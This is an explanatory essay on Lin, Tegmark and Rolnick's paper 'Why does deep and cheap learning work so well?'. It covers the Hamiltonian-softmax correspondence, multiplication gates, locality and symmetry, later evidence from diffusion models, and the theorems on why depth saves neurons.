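# "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?" by Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, and its account of the renormalization group

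## What puzzle does the paper address?

*Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?*, published in the *Journal of Statistical Physics* in 2017, is a theoretical paper about artificial neural networks, the adjustable mathematical functions behind most present-day artificial intelligence. It was written by Henry Lin, a physicist at Harvard, and Max Tegmark and David Rolnick, a physicist and a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mathematicians had already proved that a large enough network can approximate practically any function, but for almost all functions the network would have to be larger than anyone could ever build. The puzzle is why networks of ordinary size can nevertheless recognise faces and write captions for photographs. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick look for part of the explanation in the physics of the processes that produce the data.

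### Networks and their parameters

A feedforward neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as the probabilities that the image shows a cat or a dog. The computation runs in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W of numbers, the weights, and adds a list b of constants, the biases. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function, to each entry of the result. In the notation of Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, layer l computes

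f_l(x) = σ(W_l x + b_l)

and the output of each layer is the input of the next. Each entry in a layer is one neuron. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers; a shallow network here has one of them and a deep network has several. The activation function is indispensable, because one linear map followed by another is again a linear map, and without σ a hundred layers could express nothing that a single layer could not. A common choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^-z), which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1.

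The network's parameters are its weights and biases, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. A network with a million input pixels, one hidden layer of ten neurons and two outputs has 10,000,032 parameters: ten million weights and ten biases for the hidden layer, and twenty weights and two biases for the outputs.

### The counting problem

There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images with one million pixels and 256 brightness levels, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Specifying an arbitrary function that gives the probability of "cat" for every possible image would take a list of that many probabilities, far more than the roughly 10^78 atoms in the universe. Yet, as Lin and colleagues point out, networks in 2016 did well at such tasks with only thousands or millions of parameters. Networks have grown since then, but even a trillion (10^12) parameters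 is far fewer than the list would need.

In *Connections between physics and deep learning*, a talk recorded in August 2016, Tegmark (2017) used the example of telling two friends apart in million-pixel black-and-white images, of which there are still 2^1,000,000. Tegmark called what networks do a "combinatorial swindle" that replaces exponentiation with multiplication. Writing down an arbitrary function of n inputs with v possible values each takes v^n numbers, while a working network has roughly v times n, up to a constant factor. For the greyscale image, v times n is 256 million.

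Functions are easiest to count when they are Boolean, taking n bits and returning one. There are 2^n possible inputs and two possible answers for each, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions, as shown in the University of Waterloo's lecture notes *Boolean Circuits*. That makes 16 functions of two bits, 256 of three, and more than four billion of five. Specifying one function of n bits from among all of these possibilities takes 2^n bits. Once n exceeds 260, slightly more than the number of pixels in a 16-by-16 black-and-white image, a generic function takes more bits to describe than there are atoms in the universe.

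Whatever its design, a network needs at least 2^n bits of parameter memory to be able to compute every Boolean function of n variables. If its parameters occupy B bits, they have at most 2^B different settings, so the network can compute at most 2^B different functions, and there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions to cover. Claude Shannon used the same kind of count for circuits built from logic gates. His argument implies that circuits whose size grows only as a power of n can compute almost none of these functions.

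Small circuits can still compute some functions. The parity of n bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, needs a circuit whose size grows only in proportion to n. Networks cannot be good at functions in general, so the narrower puzzle is why the functions people want to compute are so often among the rare ones that small networks can compute.

### Why universal approximation is not an answer

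Textbooks often explain the power of neural networks with a universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons can approximate any continuous function on the n-dimensional unit cube to within any chosen error at every point. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar result for a wider range of functions and activation functions. Later work, as Berzal recounts, showed that one hidden layer with a continuous activation function suffices if and only if that activation function is not a polynomial.

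Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the intuition for how a neural network can fit any curve. A sigmoid neuron with a very large weight is almost a step function. The difference between two steps is a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can approximate the curve. But the number of bumps needed grows exponentially with dimension. At a resolution of one tenth, an interval takes ten bumps, a square takes a hundred, and an n-dimensional cube takes 10^n.

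Hornik and colleagues, who proved some of these theorems, wrote that their results did not address how many neurons a given accuracy requires. Cybenko, who proved another, strongly suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) surveys later results, which show that a shallow network with on the order of ε^(-d/k) neurons can approximate, within an error ε, any function of d inputs that has k derivatives. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, this gives about 10^5 neurons for ten inputs, 10^50 for a hundred, and 10^500,000 for a million. These are upper bounds for the whole class of functions, and a particular function may need far fewer neurons.

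Some classes of function have much better guarantees. The statistician Andrew Barron proved that if the high-frequency part of a function is small enough that a certain integral over its Fourier transform is finite, then a network with N hidden neurons can bring the average error down to C/√N. The constant C depends on the function, but the exponent does not depend on the number of inputs. We can therefore identify mathematically some families of functions that small networks handle well. Whether the function that separates cats from dogs belongs to one of them depends on what the animals look like and how cameras record them, so Lin and colleagues bring in physics.

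### Expressibility, efficiency and learnability

Tegmark splits the question of how good a network is into three. Expressibility concerns which functions a network can represent. Efficiency concerns how many neurons, connections or parameters it needs to represent them. Learnability concerns how quickly training can find good parameters. The universal approximation theorems deal with expressibility. The paper deals mainly with efficiency and to a lesser extent with expressibility, and leaves learnability aside.

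Parity functions can be represented compactly but are hard to learn. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) computes the parity of n bits with a balanced tree of n - 1 identical nodes, each of which combines two bits into one. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the error. It cannot learn the class of parity functions in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. That older result left open the possibility that only some functions in the class were hard. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) largely ruled this out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. They proved that for any fixed parity function above a minimal size, a noisy form of gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer fails to produce anything meaningful.

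So even if a small network provably exists for some task, training may fail completely to find it. Whatever Lin and colleagues show about efficiency can explain why success is possible, but not why training achieves it.

### From Bayes' theorem to a network layer

To connect images with physics, the authors rewrite the classification problem. Let x be the data, say an image, and y what someone wants to infer from it, say "cat" or "dog". A classifier should return p(y|x), the probability of each animal given the image. Physics usually runs the other way, from causes to observations, and so it describes p(x|y), the probability that a given cause produces a given image. Bayes' theorem turns one into the other:

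p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y') p(y')

where the sum runs over all classes y', and p(y) is the prior probability, meaning how common the class is before anyone looks at the image. Now take negative logarithms and define

H_y(x) = -ln p(x|y) and μ_y = -ln p(y).

Statisticians call the first quantity the surprisal, because it is large when the data are improbable. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick also call it the Hamiltonian, which in physics is the function that gives a system's energy. In thermal equilibrium the probability of a state is proportional to e^(-energy/temperature), so the negative logarithm of the probability is the energy, up to a scale and an additive constant. Using the term requires no assumptions about the data, since any probability distribution has a logarithm.

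With these definitions the product p(x|y) p(y) equals e^(-H_y(x) - μ_y), and Bayes' theorem becomes

p(y|x) = e^(-H_y(x) - μ_y) / Σ e^(-H_y'(x) - μ_y').

The right-hand side is the softmax function, a standard last layer for classifiers. It exponentiates every number in a list and divides each result by their total, so that they add up to 1. If H and μ are the lists of values over all classes, then p = softmax(-H(x) - μ). A network that can compute H therefore needs just one more layer, with μ as its bias, to output the ideal classification probabilities.

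A toy case with three black-or-white pixels makes this concrete. Suppose that each pixel in a cat picture is black with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and that each pixel in a dog picture is black with probability 0.5. A quarter of all pictures show cats. For a picture with three black pixels:

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the picture given the animal | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
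| Surprisal H | 0.669 | 2.079 |
| Prior probability | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Bias term μ | 1.386 | 0.288 |
| H + μ | 2.056 | 2.367 |
| e^-(H + μ) | 0.128 | 0.094 |
| Probability of the animal given the picture | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The picture is about four times as probable for a cat, but dogs are three times as common, so the classifier gives the cat only a slightly higher probability. Taking the logarithm also turns the product over pixels into a sum. Each black pixel adds 0.223 to the cat's surprisal and each white one adds 1.609, so H is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. This would still be true with a million pixels, and two classes would then need about two million parameters, whereas an arbitrary function would need 2^1,000,000. Real pixels are not independent, and the paper's argument depends on how much of this reduction in parameters remains when they interact.

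Computing H is sufficient for classification but not necessary. Adding the same amount to every softmax input leaves the outputs unchanged, so only the differences between classes matter. In the example, the gap of 0.311 between the two totals is enough to determine the answer. A network could in principle classify well without representing either surprisal correctly, so a simple H only puts an upper bound on how difficult the task is.

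Lin and colleagues set out the correspondence between the two fields as a dictionary. These are its most useful entries, with short glosses:

| Physics | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Hamiltonian | Surprisal, -ln p |
| Simple Hamiltonian | Cheap learning |
| Quadratic Hamiltonian | Gaussian (bell-shaped) probability distribution |
| Locality: things directly affect only their neighbours | Sparsity: most weights are zero |
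| Hamiltonian that stays the same under shifts in position | Convolutional network, which reuses the same weights at every position |
| Computing p from H | Softmax |
| Spin: a magnetic unit that points up or down | Bit |
| Relevant operator: a term that matters at large scales | Feature |
| Irrelevant operator: a term that fades at large scales | Noise |

### Cheap and deep

The thesis has two parts, one for each adjective in the title. Learning can be "cheap", meaning that it takes far fewer parameters than an arbitrary function of the same inputs would need, because the Hamiltonians behind real data tend to be polynomials of low degree with local interactions and symmetries. Depth helps because the world tends to produce data through a sequence of simpler steps, which a deep network can undo one at a time, and because some functions require a much larger network when there are fewer layers.

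The authors softened this claim between versions. They opened the 2016 abstract by claiming that the success of deep learning "depends" on physics as well as mathematics, and Tegmark said in his talk that August that mathematics and computer science alone could not supply the full answer. In the abstract published in 2017, they wrote "could depend" instead, and wrote that small networks can "frequently" approximate the functions of practical interest. The softer wording fits the argument better. Showing that success does depend on physics would require showing that networks do worse on data without these properties, whereas "could depend" requires only a mechanism that works and some reason to think that real data meet its conditions.

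## Why might a small network be enough?

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick propose a mechanism based on multiplication. A layer of a network forms weighted sums, so a network that can also multiply can compute any polynomial. If the Hamiltonian is a polynomial, adding a softmax layer on top gives the ideal classification probabilities. The size of the network depends on the number of neurons needed for each multiplication, which is four.

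### A multiplication gate

Near zero, any smooth activation function σ has a Taylor expansion

σ(z) = σ₀ + σ₁z + σ₂z²/2 + σ₃z³/6 + σ₄z⁴/24 + …

where σ₀ is its value at zero, σ₁ its slope, σ₂ its second derivative, and so on. Adding σ(z) and σ(-z) cancels the odd powers:

σ(z) + σ(-z) = 2σ₀ + σ₂z² + σ₄z⁴/12 + …

Two neurons with inputs z and -z therefore compute a square, apart from a constant and a small error. Two squares give a product, because (u + v)² - (u - v)² = 4uv. So Lin and colleagues use four neurons and combine their outputs as

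m(u,v) = [σ(u+v) + σ(-u-v) - σ(u-v) - σ(-u+v)] / 4σ₂.

The constants cancel, the squares leave uv, and the fourth powers leave an error:

m(u,v) = uv [1 + (σ₄/6σ₂)(u² + v²) + …].

The relative error shrinks with the square of the inputs. The network can therefore multiply the inputs u and v by a small number λ and divide the output by λ², and the result approaches uv as λ goes to zero. The paper's text mistakenly gives the limit as λ going to infinity, but the figure caption gives it correctly.

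The gate also needs σ₂ to be nonzero. The sigmoid has no curvature at zero, so each neuron needs a bias to shift its input to a curved part of the function. With a bias of 1, the gate's output for 2 × 3 is 1.01 at λ = 1, 5.83 at λ = 0.1 and 5.998 at λ = 0.01.

For any given polynomial, therefore, a network of fixed size can approximate it to any accuracy over a bounded range of inputs. The network has slightly more than four neurons per multiplication, because some neurons only copy values forward to later layers. This guarantee is stronger than that of the universal approximation theorems, which allow the network to grow without limit as the permitted error shrinks, but it covers a narrower class of functions.

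Greater accuracy instead requires larger weights and more precise arithmetic. At λ = 0.01, the output weights in the example are about 27,500, and they multiply a difference of about 0.0002 between sums of numbers near 0.73. Lin and colleagues concede that training cannot produce arbitrarily large weights, but they consider λ = 0.1 good enough for a reasonable approximation.

For inputs that are all 0 or 1, a single sigmoid neuron can multiply any number of them at once. The product of k bits is 1 only when their sum is k, so the neuron can compute

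σ(β(x₁ + … + x_k - k + ½)).

If every bit is 1, the input to σ is β/2. If any bit is 0, the input is -β/2 or lower. For large β, the output is very close to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Lin and colleagues state that a β above about 23 is enough for ten correct decimal places, but the error is about e^(-β/2), so ten places require a β of about 46. One hidden layer with a neuron for each product, followed by a layer that adds their outputs, can compute any polynomial in bits.

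However, being a polynomial restricts a function very little. Every function of n bits is a polynomial with at most 2^n terms. For continuous inputs, a general polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n+d)!/(n!d!) coefficients. For a million pixels, that is about 500 billion at degree 2 and 4 × 10^22 at degree 4. A small network is enough only if most of these coefficients are zero or equal to one another. Lin and colleagues give three reasons to expect this.

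### Low order, locality and symmetry

The first expectation is that the Hamiltonian is a polynomial of low degree. Most Hamiltonians in physics have a degree between two and four. The degree is two for a mass on a spring and four for the Standard Model of particle physics. One reason is that the first few terms of a Taylor expansion often describe small disturbances well. Another is renormalization, since high-order terms tend to become negligible when one observes a system only at large scales.

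Two statistical arguments also apply outside physics. First, by the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent contributions tends towards a Gaussian distribution, which has a quadratic Hamiltonian. Second, suppose we know only the averages of certain products of up to d variables in some data. The maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes the least beyond those averages, is the exponential of a polynomial of degree d or less.

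Lin and colleagues warn that low order can disappear when some variables go unrecorded, or when we observe only complicated functions of them. For example, let a magnetic spin s, equal to +1 or -1, interact with several other spins through the Hamiltonian -s(w₁x₁ + … + w_kx_k), which has degree two. If nobody records s, the Hamiltonian of the remaining spins is, up to a constant,

-ln cosh(w₁x₁ + … + w_kx_k)

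and its expansion contains products of four, six and more spins. This caveat matters for photographs, because a camera records the light that reaches its lens and almost none of the variables that produced the scene. The paper's claim is accordingly modest: low order is more common than it would be if nature picked polynomials at random.

The second expectation is locality. A local Hamiltonian on a grid contains products of neighbouring variables and few others, so the number of nonzero coefficients grows only in proportion to n. Distant pixels can still be correlated through chains of neighbours. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick again caution that transforming local variables arbitrarily makes them non-local, and that this might happen in some collections of images.

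The third is symmetry. If the data have the same statistics at every position, the coefficients must also be the same at every position. A linear map from n variables to n variables that has this symmetry is a convolution, the operation that gives convolutional networks their name. This also saves computation because the fast Fourier transform can compute a convolution with about n log₂ n multiplications instead of n². For a million pixels, that is about 20 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

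A recording of air pressure by a microphone at n successive moments shows how much the three assumptions save together. For n = 1,000:

| Assumption added | Remaining terms | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 | 1 constant, 1,000 linear terms, 1,000 squares, 499,500 products of two different pressures | 501,501 |
| Only neighbouring moments interact | 1 constant, 1,000 linear terms, 1,000 squares, 999 products | 3,000 |
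| The same at every moment | 1 of each kind | 4 |

Lin and colleagues give 2n and 3 for the last two steps, where the count here is 3n and 4. The counts match if we leave out the linear terms, which vanish when the microphone measures pressure relative to its average.

The example is more useful for showing the arithmetic than for modeling sound. A Hamiltonian with these four coefficients describes simple random noise, in which the correlation between the values at two moments decays exponentially with the time between them. Describing the rhythms and repetitions of speech and music would require many more terms.

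### Do images fit these expectations?

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, describe a study in which Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park, then averaged the contrast over larger and larger blocks of pixels, up to 32 by 32. If the pixels were independent, the central limit theorem implies that these averages would become more and more Gaussian. Instead, after rescaling, the distribution kept the same non-Gaussian shape at every block size, with more extreme values than a Gaussian would have.

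The philosophers of science Robert Batterman and James Woodward agree with Lin and colleagues that facts about the world help explain why networks succeed. But they doubt that the relevant facts for image recognition are about simple functions from physics. In their view, correlations among many pixels at once distinguish a cat from a dog, and a function that computes such correlations is likely to be complicated.

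As evidence, Batterman and Woodward offer a comparison they made with the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They turned the 28-by-28-pixel images black and white. For each digit, they plotted how often two pixels a given distance and direction apart were both white, and did the same for three pixels. The three-pixel plots separated digits such as 4 and 7 clearly better than the two-pixel plots. Batterman and Woodward judged this from the plots and did not measure how accurately either statistic could classify a digit.

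A simple Hamiltonian can still produce complicated correlations. For black-and-white pixels, even a Hamiltonian of degree two generally produces correlations among three, four or more pixels. The MNIST plots are therefore compatible with a Hamiltonian of low degree.

Batterman and Woodward's other objection is that the interesting question is how networks find functions that work on new images. Lin and colleagues' best reply comes from their own caveats. They wrote that locality has to be judged case by case, and that a trained network's weights may not reveal a low-degree Hamiltonian even where there is one, because data are limited and training is imperfect. They also set learnability aside from the start. This defends them against the charge of failing at something they did not attempt, but someone still has to show that the three expectations hold for images.

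### Locality and symmetry in image generators

Some of the best evidence comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing random noise step by step. At each step the network estimates the score, the direction in which the probability of the noisy image rises fastest. In the terms used here, the score is minus the gradient of the Hamiltonian. A network that learned the score of its training set perfectly could only reproduce the training images, so any new image must come from an error in the learned score.

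Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, proposed that the imperfections are locality and translation symmetry. They derived the best possible estimate of the score when each pixel may depend only on a small patch around it and the rule must be the same everywhere except near the image's edges. This gave them an explicit formula that needs no training and assembles new images as mosaics of patches from the training images. They fitted only the patch size at each stage of the process, then gave both the formula and trained convolutional networks the same initial noise.

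The formula's images closely matched the networks' images. On four standard sets of small images, the median r² for the best-matched network was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The formula also reproduced typical mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late stages each patch is less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can form in one part of the image without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

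The agreement was weaker for a network with attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence one another directly. On 100 images from such a network, Kamb and Ganguli found a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only reproduces training images. Translation symmetry also failed for one of the two network designs on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. A version of the formula with different rules at different positions predicted that design better, probably because eyes and mouths appear in roughly the same place in every portrait.

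Convolutional networks have locality and symmetry built in, so these results alone cannot show that images have the same properties. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) computed the best linear method of removing noise, which depends only on the correlations between pixels, not on a network's architecture. This method showed much the same locality as the trained networks, which suggests that the locality comes from the images.

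The pattern also depends on the images. Lukoianov and colleagues found that each pixel depended mainly on its surroundings on CIFAR10, a varied set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. On centred portraits, they found that the dependence followed the layout of a face, linking one eye to the other, for example. So locality is a good approximation for varied photographs but a poor one for aligned faces, much as the caveats in the 2017 paper would suggest.

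The best linear method can also be derived from a Gaussian distribution, whose Hamiltonian has degree two. Trained networks resemble this method, which is some evidence for low polynomial order. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* similarly reports that qualitative features of how Stable Diffusion generates images are consistent with a Gaussian theory. But a purely Gaussian model could not reproduce the non-Gaussian contrast that Ruderman and Bialek measured, so higher-order terms must also matter.

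### Reading a Hamiltonian from a network

A more direct test is to train a network on data and extract the polynomial. In *Learning Interacting Theories from Data*, Merger, René and colleagues (2023) built an invertible network, which can be run backwards, and trained it to turn the data into plain Gaussian noise. The noise has a known quadratic Hamiltonian and the network's nonlinear steps are quadratic, so the researchers could work back through the layers and calculate the coefficients of the polynomial that the network had learned for the data.

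They tested the method on a simulated 10-by-10 grid, with one million samples from a known Hamiltonian of degree four in which only neighbours interacted. A general polynomial of this degree in 100 variables has about 4.6 million coefficients. A network with three nonlinear layers accurately recovered the interactions between neighbours and the external field at each site. It underestimated the fourth-order terms, but changes in the second-order terms compensated for this, so the learned distribution was still close to the true one in its means, variances and third-order statistics.

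Merger and colleagues later applied the method to MNIST as well, and described images of the digit 3 through interactions among two, three and four pixels. This shows that real images can be given a low-degree description, but not that higher-degree terms are absent, because the researchers cut off the polynomial at degree four to keep the calculation manageable. The network can represent only distributions with a single peak, whereas the distribution of a set of images may have many. According to an interview with the Bernstein Network, a computational neuroscience organisation, the method's practical limit was around 1,000 pixels, far short of the million in the paper's opening example.

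### Networks with more parameters than data

Even if a small network is enough, people often train much larger ones. Many have more parameters than training examples, and some can fit the training data perfectly even with random labels. A network that can memorise random labels can also fit the correct labels in many ways that would fail on new data. The argument from cheap learning shows that a small network can represent a good function, but it does not explain why training a large network produces a good function when many bad ones fit the training data equally well.

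Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on functions of seven bits, using 64 of the 128 possible inputs for training and the other 64 for testing. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and picking one of them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. Trained networks did much better when the target function was simple, meaning that a compression program could greatly shorten its list of outputs.

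The researchers traced this to a bias that exists before training. A network with random parameters was far more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, but in ordinary networks the probability of each one falls at about the same rate, so complex functions do not outweigh the simple ones.

They then weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but the network did significantly worse on simple targets. The number of parameters cannot explain this difference, because it was the same in both versions. Both versions performed poorly on very complex targets.

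Generalisation also depends on the data. Batterman and Woodward stress that the same network, with the same parameters and biases, can generalise from real labels and fail to generalise from random ones. They also cite comparisons from 2022 in which methods based on decision trees outperformed neural networks on tables of data, where neighbouring columns may be unrelated.

Given these results, the paper's three expectations (low order, locality and symmetry) may matter more because they make the right function one that a large network tends to learn than because they allow a network to be small. But a short description doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a function. Parity can be defined in one line, yet gradient descent fails to learn it.

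## Why does depth help?

A photograph may not have a simple Hamiltonian, because the camera records only the last stage of a long process. Lin and colleagues therefore base their argument for depth on the whole process.

### Undoing a process one step at a time

Call the cause y₀ and the data x = y_n, with intermediate stages y₁, y₂ and so on. The process is a Markov chain if each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage immediately before it. A matrix M_i of transition probabilities then describes step i, and the probabilities of the final data are

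p_n = M_n M_(n-1) … M₁ p₀.

The paper's example from physics is the Planck satellite, which measured the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. About ten cosmological parameters grow over four steps into 10^12 measurements. The last column of this table combines the size of each dataset with the running times that Lin and colleagues give for existing methods, leaving out constant factors:

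| Stage | Content | Numbers | Operations to infer it from the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ | Cosmological parameters, such as the density of dark matter | 10 | 10^12 |
| y₁ | Power spectrum: how strongly density varies at each scale | 10^4 | 10^16 |
| y₂ | Map of the background radiation | 10^8 | 3 × 10^13 |
| y₃ | Sky maps at several frequencies, with radio noise from our galaxy | 10^9 | 10^12 |
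| y₄ | Raw telescope data | 10^12 | – |

Cosmologists want to go from the bottom of the table to the top. The paper's theorem about this uses sufficient statistics, summaries of the data that keep all the information the data hold about some quantity. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from any other sufficient statistic, so that it contains nothing superfluous. Let T_i be the minimal sufficient statistic of x for stage y_i. The theorem states that T_i is a function of T_(i+1), so the best summary for one stage is all that one needs to compute the best summary for the stage before it. The proof is short:

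1. Once we know y_(i+1), the data x tell us nothing more about y_i. This is the Markov property read backwards, and it follows from Bayes' theorem.
2. Therefore p(y_i|x) = Σ p(y_i|y_(i+1)) p(y_(i+1)|x), where the sum runs over all values of y_(i+1).
3. The first factor does not involve x, and the second depends on x only through T_(i+1). So T_(i+1) is a sufficient statistic for y_i as well.
4. Since T_i is minimal, one can compute it from T_(i+1).

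Repeating this from the data upwards gives the ideal classifier as a composition of functions, one for each step of the process.

Suppose, for example, that an animal's ear shape depends on whether it is a cat or a dog, and that the pixels in its image depend only on its ear shape. Cats and dogs are equally common, and 90% of cats but only 30% of dogs have pointed ears; the rest have floppy ears. By Bayes' theorem, an animal with pointed ears is a cat with probability 0.75, and one with floppy ears is a cat with probability 0.125. If the probability of pointed ears given the pixels is 0.8, then the probability of a cat is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.625, which depends on the image only through the number 0.8.

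### Short processes that are hard to reverse

The theorem does not show that any of these functions is easy to compute. The list of probabilities p(y_i|x) is always a minimal sufficient statistic, and with that choice each backward step is only a matrix multiplication. But if y_i is a black-and-white image with a million pixels, the list has 2^1,000,000 entries.

The theorem also applies to almost any process because, as Lin and colleagues point out, one can turn any process into a Markov chain by including the relevant past in the present state. It therefore applies to encrypted messages. A short program can choose a random key and scramble a text in a series of quick steps, and in principle the ideal inference undoes those steps in reverse order. But people design ciphers so that nobody can do this in practice without the key.

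Similarly, Lin and colleagues argue that the 32 parameters of the standard model of particle physics define the probability distribution of all megapixel images of a galaxy. This shows that the distribution has a short description, but nobody could calculate a galaxy's image probabilities from particle physics. They claim only that it is "plausible" that networks can implement each step efficiently. In the Planck example, the steps are computationally feasible because cosmologists, including Tegmark, found a good method for each one.

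Those methods also lose a little information about the cause. A sufficient statistic keeps all the information the data contain about the cause, and no function of the data can contain more. A summary that loses a little of it may be far easier to compute, and coarse-graining in physics is one way to make such summaries.

### The cost of flattening

If each backward step can be computed by a small network, stacking these networks gives an efficient deep one. The universal approximation theorems imply that a network with a single hidden layer can compute nearly the same function. Lin and colleagues call such a replacement flattening. The flattening cost is the number of neurons in the smallest adequate replacement, divided by the number in the original network. Another version of the cost counts connections (nonzero weights) instead of neurons. A no-flattening theorem is a proof that the cost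 is greater than 1.

Depth can reduce the number of connections a network needs, even without activation functions, when extra layers don't expand what it can compute. If a linear map from 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a matrix of rank 10, its outputs depend on only ten combinations of the inputs. Connecting every input directly to every output takes 1,000,000 connections. A hidden layer of ten neurons can compute the ten combinations first, which takes 10,000 connections on each side, or 20,000 in total. The ratio of the two totals, called the flattening cost, is 50.

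The fast Fourier transform is another example. For 1,024 values, it replaces one matrix that has 1,048,576 nonzero entries with ten sparse matrices that have 2,048 each. These savings depend on special structure, because a typical matrix has full rank and no sparse factors.

### Multiplying n numbers in one layer

The paper's best-known theorem is that a network with one hidden layer needs a minimum of 2^n neurons to multiply n inputs. It assumes a smooth activation function σ whose Taylor coefficients are all nonzero up to degree n. "Multiply" here means that if we expand the output in powers of the inputs, the terms up to degree n add up to exactly x₁x₂…x_n. Rescaling then makes the remaining error as small as we like, as with the four-neuron multiplication gate.

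To see that 2^n neurons are enough, give each neuron a different combination of signs s₁, …, s_n, each +1 or -1, and add up the outputs as

x₁x₂…x_n ≈ (1/2^nσ_n) Σ s₁s₂…s_n σ(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s_nx_n)

where σ_n is the nth derivative of σ at zero. For n = 2 this is the four-neuron gate. Any term of degree n or less, other than the full product, lacks at least one variable x_i. Flipping s_i leaves that term unchanged inside σ but reverses the sign in front, so the contributions cancel in pairs. The full product picks up the factor s₁s₂…s_n twice, which makes every contribution positive. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same identity, describes it as a central difference scheme, and notes related constructions in a 1999 survey by Allan Pinkus.

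The other half of the proof shows that fewer than 2^n neurons are not enough. Suppose there are m neurons, and let a_ij be the weight from input i to neuron j. Each subset S of the inputs gives a list of m numbers, one for each neuron j, where each number is the product of the weights a_ij over all i in S. There are 2^n subsets, so there are 2^n lists. If m were less than 2^n, some combination of the lists, with coefficients that are not all zero, would add up to zero.

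Differentiating the network's output with respect to the inputs in S produces these products of weights, so the same combination of derivatives must also vanish. Let s be the size of the largest subsets in the combination. Their derivatives can be arranged to come from the degree-n part of the output, and each leaves the product of the inputs outside its subset. The smaller subsets then involve only terms of degree below n, which are zero by assumption. This leaves a sum of different products with nonzero coefficients, which cannot be zero. So m is at least 2^n.

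Complexity theorists already knew a closely related result. According to *Proof Complexity Lower Bounds from Algebraic Circuit Complexity* (2016), Kayal observed in 2008 that writing x₁x₂…x_n as a sum of powers of linear expressions takes exponentially many terms, and the argument also used partial derivatives.

A deep network can multiply the inputs in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. For 32 inputs, this tree has 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 gates of four neurons each, or 124 neurons in five hidden layers. The paper gives the number as 160. A network with a single hidden layer needs 4,294,967,296 neurons. It would also need much greater precision, because if we scale the inputs by 0.1, we have to multiply the output by 10^32, whereas each gate in the tree multiplies its output by only 100.

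This theorem does not fit easily with the paper's case for small networks, which relies on Hamiltonians of degree two to four. A product of four inputs takes 16 neurons in one layer and 12 in a tree, so depth hardly matters at that degree. The exponential growth in neurons matters when simple steps combine into a complicated function. Five quadratic steps in a row, for instance, can produce a polynomial of degree 32.

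### Uniform approximation and intermediate depths

Rolnick and Tegmark (2017) showed in *The Power of Deeper Networks for Expressing Natural Functions* that approximating the product uniformly over a region, with arbitrarily small error, also takes exactly 2^n neurons in one hidden layer if the Taylor coefficients of σ are nonzero up to degree 2n. Dropping the stricter requirement of matching Taylor coefficients therefore doesn't allow a smaller network when the error must become arbitrarily small.

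They extended the result to sparse polynomials, which have few terms. To compute a polynomial with c terms, a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1/c times as many neurons as it would for whichever single term requires the most. A polynomial with a thousand terms, one of them a product of 32 inputs, therefore needs more than four million neurons.

The words "arbitrarily small" matter because a network can be very accurate without computing the product at all. If 32 inputs all lie between -½ and ½, their product is at most 2^-32 in absolute value, so a network that always returns zero is accurate to nine decimal places.

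Rolnick and Tegmark also asked what happens between one hidden layer and a full tree. With k hidden layers, one can divide the inputs into groups, multiply each group with the one-layer construction, and pass the results on. Groups of about n^(1/k) inputs give a total on the order of n^((k-1)/k) × 2^(n^(1/k)) neurons. For n = 16:

| Hidden layers | Group sizes | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 65,536 |
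| 2 | 4, then 4 | 4 × 16 + 16 = 80 |
| 4 | 2 at every layer | 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 = 60 |

Nearly all the saving comes from adding the second layer. The first total is exact, and the others are upper bounds. Rolnick and Tegmark conjectured that grouping is roughly optimal, so that for any fixed k the number of neurons must grow exponentially with n^(1/k). As support, they trained networks of various widths and depths to multiply 20 numbers, and the error dropped roughly where the formula predicted.

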